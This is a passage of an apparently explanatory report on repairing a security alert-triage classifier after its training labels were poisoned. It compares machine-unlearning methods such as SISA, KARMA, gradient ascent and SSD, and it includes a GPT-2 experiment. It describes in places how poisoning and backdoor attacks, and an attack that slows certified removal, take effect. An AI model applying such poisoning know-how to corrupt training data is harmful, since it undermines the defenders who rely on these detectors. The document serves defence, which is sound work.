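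Deletion is the right repair when the attacker added examples instead of changing existing ones. If an outsider had sent 391 harmless alerts to dilute the pattern, deleting them would restore 26/130 exactly, and there would be no wrong labels to correct.

Correction also requires knowing the right label. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) concentrate on removal because developers often can't obtain corrected data. If someone changed a verdict, a SOC can restore the original from its label history, but if the original was an honest mistake, an analyst has to investigate the alert again.

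### Subtracting an example from a sum

The idea of unlearning comes from computer security as well as privacy. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, wanted to repair detectors quickly after someone had polluted their training data. Their method suits algorithms that use the data only through a small number of sums:

1. During training, compute each sum Gₖ = Σᵢ gₖ(xᵢ, yᵢ) over all examples, where gₖ is a fixed function of an example and its label, and store the sums with the model.
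2. To remove an example, subtract its value of gₖ from each sum.
3. Recalculate the model from the new sums.

The result is identical to full retraining, because retraining would have produced the same sums.

Naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters, works this way. It estimates the probability of a label L for an alert with features F₁ to Fₘ as

P(L) × P(F₁ | L) × … × P(Fₘ | L) / [P(F₁) × … × P(Fₘ)]

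and each of these probabilities is one count divided by another. For instance, P(F₁ | attack) is the number of attacks with feature F₁ divided by the number of attacks. Suppose the invented window holds 1,000 attacks of all kinds, and one program name occurs in the 130 alerts with the intruder's pattern and nowhere else. The counts change as follows:

| Count | After the flips | After deletion | After correction |
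|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 980 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Attacks with the program name | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Harmless alerts | 51,020 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Harmless alerts with the program name | 124 | 104 | 104 |

The software can make these changes without reading the other 51,980 verdicts. It can correct a label as easily as delete one, by subtracting the alert from the old label's counts and adding it to the new label's. The counting model is naive Bayes with one feature.

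Cao and Yang tested the method on a reimplementation of Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript. They added crafted malware, equal to 10% of the training set, with five features that no harmless program had. The detector gave these features so much weight that its recall on ordinary malware fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Unlearning the crafted files brought recall back to 93.1%. Full retraining took 26 hours, while removing one file took about a second. However, unlearning takes longer as the number of files grows, and retraining was faster once more than 63% of the training set had to be removed.

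Zozzle also selects its features from the training data, so the researchers had to update the selected features as well as the classifier. They call everything a system derives from a piece of data its lineage. In a SOC, the lineage of a false verdict can include AACT's investigated shares, an agent's summary of past alerts, and any closures by the poisoned model that the SOC recorded as new verdicts. Removing the verdict only from the classifier leaves all of these in place.

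Many algorithms recompute their sums in repeated passes, each improving the model left by the one before. For these, Cao and Yang subtract the example and continue training from the old model, which is usually close to the new solution. A detector of malicious PDF files needed an average of 2.4 passes this way, compared with 42 from scratch. The result is exact if training always ends at the same solution. A neural network has many possible solutions, so continuing from a poisoned one may lead to a solution that training from scratch would not reach.

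### Shards and slices

SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, makes exact unlearning possible for neural networks by limiting how far each example's influence can spread. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards and train one model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train its model on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then add the second slice, continue training and save another, and so on.
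3. Let the models vote on each new input.
4. To remove an example, return to the checkpoint saved just before its slice was added, and repeat the training from there without it.

If 20 bad labels fall at random over 20 shards, the expected number of shards with at least one is

20 × [1 − (19/20)²⁰] ≈ 12.8

so the SOC would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. If it assigned alerts to shards by type, all 20 labels would be in one shard, and it would retrain one. Slices help less when there are many bad labels, because training must restart from the earliest affected slice. With ten slices and 20 bad labels placed at random in one shard, there is an 88% chance that the first slice contains one of them, and then the whole shard needs retraining.

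However, sharding by type would leave the other 19 models with no training on the pattern, so the system would have to send each alert to the model for its type instead of taking a vote. It would then lose the protection that voting gives against a few bad labels.

With random shards, deletion no longer repairs the system in the invented example. The six attack verdicts that the intruder left alone can be in at most six shards, so the other 14 or more models would almost certainly vote to close the alert. If the 20 verdicts were corrected instead of deleted, about 15 shards would contain at least one attack, and the majority would vote to send the alert to an analyst. Deletion is exact in both designs, meaning that it matches retraining without the 20 verdicts, but the retrained system itself gives the wrong answer.

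Each model in a sharded system also has less data to learn from. In *An Investigation on Learning, Polluting, and Unlearning the Spam Emails*, Parne, Puppaala and colleagues (2021) write that smaller shards reduce the computation needed for unlearning but lower accuracy. They report that SISA, combined with a pretrained model, made retraining 1.36 times as fast on the large image collection ImageNet, with some loss of accuracy. The loss depends on how finely engineers divide the data. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi's vote of 3,000 digit classifiers was right 94% of the time, whereas a single model trained on all the digits can exceed 99%.

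Decision trees allow a method that needs less computation. DaRE forests, which Parne and colleagues also describe, choose the upper splits of each tree mostly at random and store the counts behind the lower ones. Removing an example therefore seldom affects the top of a tree, and the software rebuilds only the branches whose best split has changed. In tests on 14 datasets, this was orders of magnitude faster than retraining, with little or no loss of accuracy. The method works on forests of independent trees, but in a boosted model like AACT's, a change in an early tree alters the errors that every later tree was trained to correct.

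### KARMA, from reported errors to a repaired model

All these methods require a list of examples to remove. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, built KARMA to produce the list from errors that users report. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect.** An administrator checks the reported errors and combines them with some correctly classified items into a test set.
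2. **Search.** KARMA groups the errors by the features they share, and for each group finds the training example that has the most features in common with it.
3. **Grow.** It forms a cluster around that example by adding the most similar training examples one at a time.
4. **Decide.** It removes the cluster from a copy of the model and repeats the test. If accuracy falls, it treats the cluster as clean. If accuracy rises, it enlarges the cluster until accuracy reaches its first peak.
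5. **Remove.** The administrator inspects the suspect clusters, and KARMA unlearns those that are polluted. It repeats the search until accuracy is good enough or no cluster improves it.

Step 4 requires many slightly different models, which is practical because KARMA can subtract a cluster from a spam filter's counts without retraining.

Cao and colleagues tested KARMA against 95 attacks on SpamBayes, the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues had also attacked, using about 466,000 training emails. In 45 of the attacks, dishonest workers mislabelled emails, and in the other 50 an attacker sent spam full of ordinary words. KARMA found between 98.0% and 99.97% of the polluted emails, with a median of 99.2%, and restored the filter's accuracy to within one percentage point of the original.

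The researchers also tried leaving the polluted emails in place and adding the correctly labelled test set to the training data. Accuracy stayed below 70% in all five cases because there were too few new examples to outweigh the polluted ones. They did not try correcting the false labels.

KARMA had far more evidence available than a SOC would. Its test sets held roughly 5,000 to 15,000 verified emails, while the SOC in the example has about four missed attacks. In the mislabelling attacks, at least 5% of the workers were dishonest, whereas 0.04% of the labels in the invented window are false. In the counting model, removing any ten of the pattern's 124 "harmless" verdicts raises the estimate to 5%, which corrects the reported error. On average, more than eight of those ten would be honest, and the administrator would have to recognise them in step 5.

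### Training on the opposite label

Parne and colleagues compared unlearning in three kinds of spam filter. They subtracted the polluted emails from the naive Bayes filter's counts, and it recovered completely on all three datasets. For decision trees and random forests, they left the polluted emails in the training data and trained the models further on copies with the opposite label, so that the two versions would cancel out.

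The forests nearly recovered. On the largest dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.7% after the attack and rose to 96.3% after the repair. The decision trees gave erratic results, shown here as recall on promotional spam:

| Dataset | Before the attack | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6% | 10.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 25.2% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 0.02% | 5.7% |

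On dataset 1 the repaired tree caught more spam than the original, so the method produced a different model from the one that existed before the attack. The method gives engineers no way to determine how much opposite training is enough. Parne and colleagues suggest adding a setting to magnify the effect where it was too weak.

Another problem with using opposite labels in this attack is that they are false. The attacker had put a shop's name into legitimate emails, so the original labels were right. In the invented example, the opposite labels would be true. Adding 20 "attack" copies beside the 20 false verdicts would give the counting model 26/150, or 17.3%, much closer to the correct 20% than deletion gets. But replacing the false labels requires no more information and leaves no contradictory examples for the next retraining.

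### Approximate methods

A neural network trained in the ordinary way has neither convenient sums nor separate shards. Approximate methods therefore change its parameters directly. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step:

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where θ are the parameters, η is the step size and the sum covers the bad examples. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to fit an example better, so adding it makes the model fit the example worse. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Applied to the intruder's 20 false labels, gradient ascent would raise the counting model's estimate past 5%, past the correct 20% and on towards 100%.

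Influence functions, which estimate how removing an example would shift the parameters, provide a natural stopping point. They can also estimate the effect of a correction:

θ_new = θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σᵢ [∇L(zᵢ, θ) − ∇L(zᵢ*, θ)]

Here zᵢ* is the same alert with the right label, n is the number of training examples, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. Leaving out the second gradient gives the update for deletion. For the counting model, the correction comes out at exactly 20%. For neural networks, the update has the same weaknesses that influence functions have in tracing.

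Some approximate methods come with a guarantee. Certified removal tracks how far the updated model may be from a retrained one and falls back on full retraining when the possible error gets too large. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed in *Hard to Forget* that an attacker can exploit this fallback. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), removing their poisoned examples increases the error of the update, which triggers retraining more often. The attack slows the repair but doesn't make its result incorrect.

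### A test of eight methods

The most thorough test of approximate unlearning against poisoning is *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested eight methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model, GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews. No method matched retraining in every test, even though each had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

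In one attack, 1,250 altered images out of 50,000 lowered the image classifier's accuracy on everything. The table gives the accuracy after several repairs, each with the full 10% of computation:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB (moves away from the old answers on the poison, keeps them elsewhere) | 84.2% |
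| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, leaving it with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Further training on clean data did well in this test, but it typically failed against attacks on a few chosen images, even though overall accuracy remained good.

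Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples shift the parameters much further than the same number of random clean examples, so a small amount of further training can't undo the shift. They also seem to shift the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on more clean data does little to reverse it. The researchers found support for both explanations in simpler linear models, but that doesn't establish that they hold throughout a deep network.

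The image attacks in these tests altered pictures but kept their labels. Results on flipped labels are more mixed. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced a method that limits each update to directions that matter little to the remaining data, and reported substantial recovery on CIFAR-10 with up to half the training examples poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested gradient-projection unlearning on a different network, also with CIFAR-10, and found that it could not maintain accuracy when flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. A method that sets many of the network's weights to zero gave the best balance in that comparison. Both studies assumed that the defender had found every flipped label.

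### When some of the bad labels stay hidden

An investigator rarely knows whether the list of bad examples is complete. To measure how much this matters, Goel and colleagues gave each method a randomly chosen subset of the manipulated images, ranging from 10% to 100% of them. They tested two kinds of manipulation. One was a backdoor, in which 1% of the images received a small white patch and a false label. The other changed only labels, swapping those of half the cat images and half the dog images in CIFAR-10.

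Retraining removed none of the backdoor's effect until the defender had found at least 80% of the poisoned images, because the remaining ones were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. In the cat and dog test, retraining improved the model steadily as the defender found more of the false labels. This test is closer to the situation of a SOC whose analysts confuse two kinds of event, and its result suggests that an incomplete clean-up is still worth doing. However, neither test had a threshold like the SOC's 5%, below which a partial improvement changes nothing.

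Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the other data, had the opposite strengths. It removed the backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poisoned images, but it had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights stood out in the backdoored model, while the mislabelled animals affected the network more evenly. SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by nearly nine percentage points in the backdoor test.

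Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD to reduce the damage to model accuracy, and report an average loss of 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for the original. *Delta-Influence* (2024) addresses KARMA's problem in neural networks. It uses influence functions to find the training examples behind a poisoned prediction and then unlearns them.

Triage has an advantage over sorting images into ten classes when the model has only two answers, closing an alert or sending it to an analyst. On medical scans with two possible labels, Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB could repair a backdoor even when the defender had identified less than half of the poisoned examples. With two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one leaves only the right one. No one appears to have tested SCRUB on a two-answer triage model.

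The value of these improvements is still unsettled, and Pawelczyk and colleagues still conclude in a January 2026 revision of their paper that the methods they tested offer limited benefit over retraining. Correcting the labels and retraining is the better-supported choice for a SOC that can retrain within hours. The case for approximate unlearning is stronger as a stopgap while a large model is being retrained.

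### Checking the repair

The most direct check is to compare the repaired model with one retrained on the corrected data. Cao and Yang define completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Engineers need to calculate it separately for each pattern, because a model could score 99.75% overall and still close all five of the week's alerts that match the intruder's pattern.

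Some disagreement between the unlearned model and a reference model retrained without the removed examples is normal, since two retrained neural networks will also differ. Training the reference model two or three times shows how much difference to expect, but this takes as much computation as the unlearning was meant to save. Once a retrained model passes its tests, the SOC may as well use it.

Researchers often check removal with a membership inference test, which takes less computation and uses the model's loss to infer whether an example was in the training data. If the test doesn't detect the example, they count it as forgotten. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. Most of the eight methods they tested did well on a standard test. They also used a more sensitive test, adding hidden random noise to some training examples and looking for traces of it in the model,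 and found that none of the methods had fully removed those examples.

They recommend testing an unlearning method on poison that the tester has planted. A SOC could do this before any real incident:

1. Copy the label store and flip some attack verdicts on one pattern in the copy.
2. Train a model on the copy and confirm that it now closes the attack.
3. Run the unlearning method on the flipped verdicts.
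4. Test whether the model sends the attack to an analyst again, as a model trained on the original labels does.

The SOC should repeat the exercise with different patterns and numbers of flips, since success against one attack is weak evidence of success against another. Some runs should give the method only half of the flipped verdicts.

After a real repair, engineers should test the affected pattern on attacks that the model never trained on, such as newly staged ones, because a model can learn the right answer for the 20 corrected alerts and still miss the next attack. The test should also include harmless alerts. If gradient ascent went too far, the model might send every alert to an analyst, which would look like perfect recall in a test that contained only attacks.

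The last check is whether the repair has harmed the model's handling of other attacks, since changing shared parameters can affect attacks that use the same program or kind of login. Engineers can run the old and repaired models on the same recent alerts and list every changed decision by pattern. Correcting false "harmless" verdicts should mostly make the model send more alerts to analysts, so any alert that the repaired model newly closes is worth reviewing before the model goes into service.
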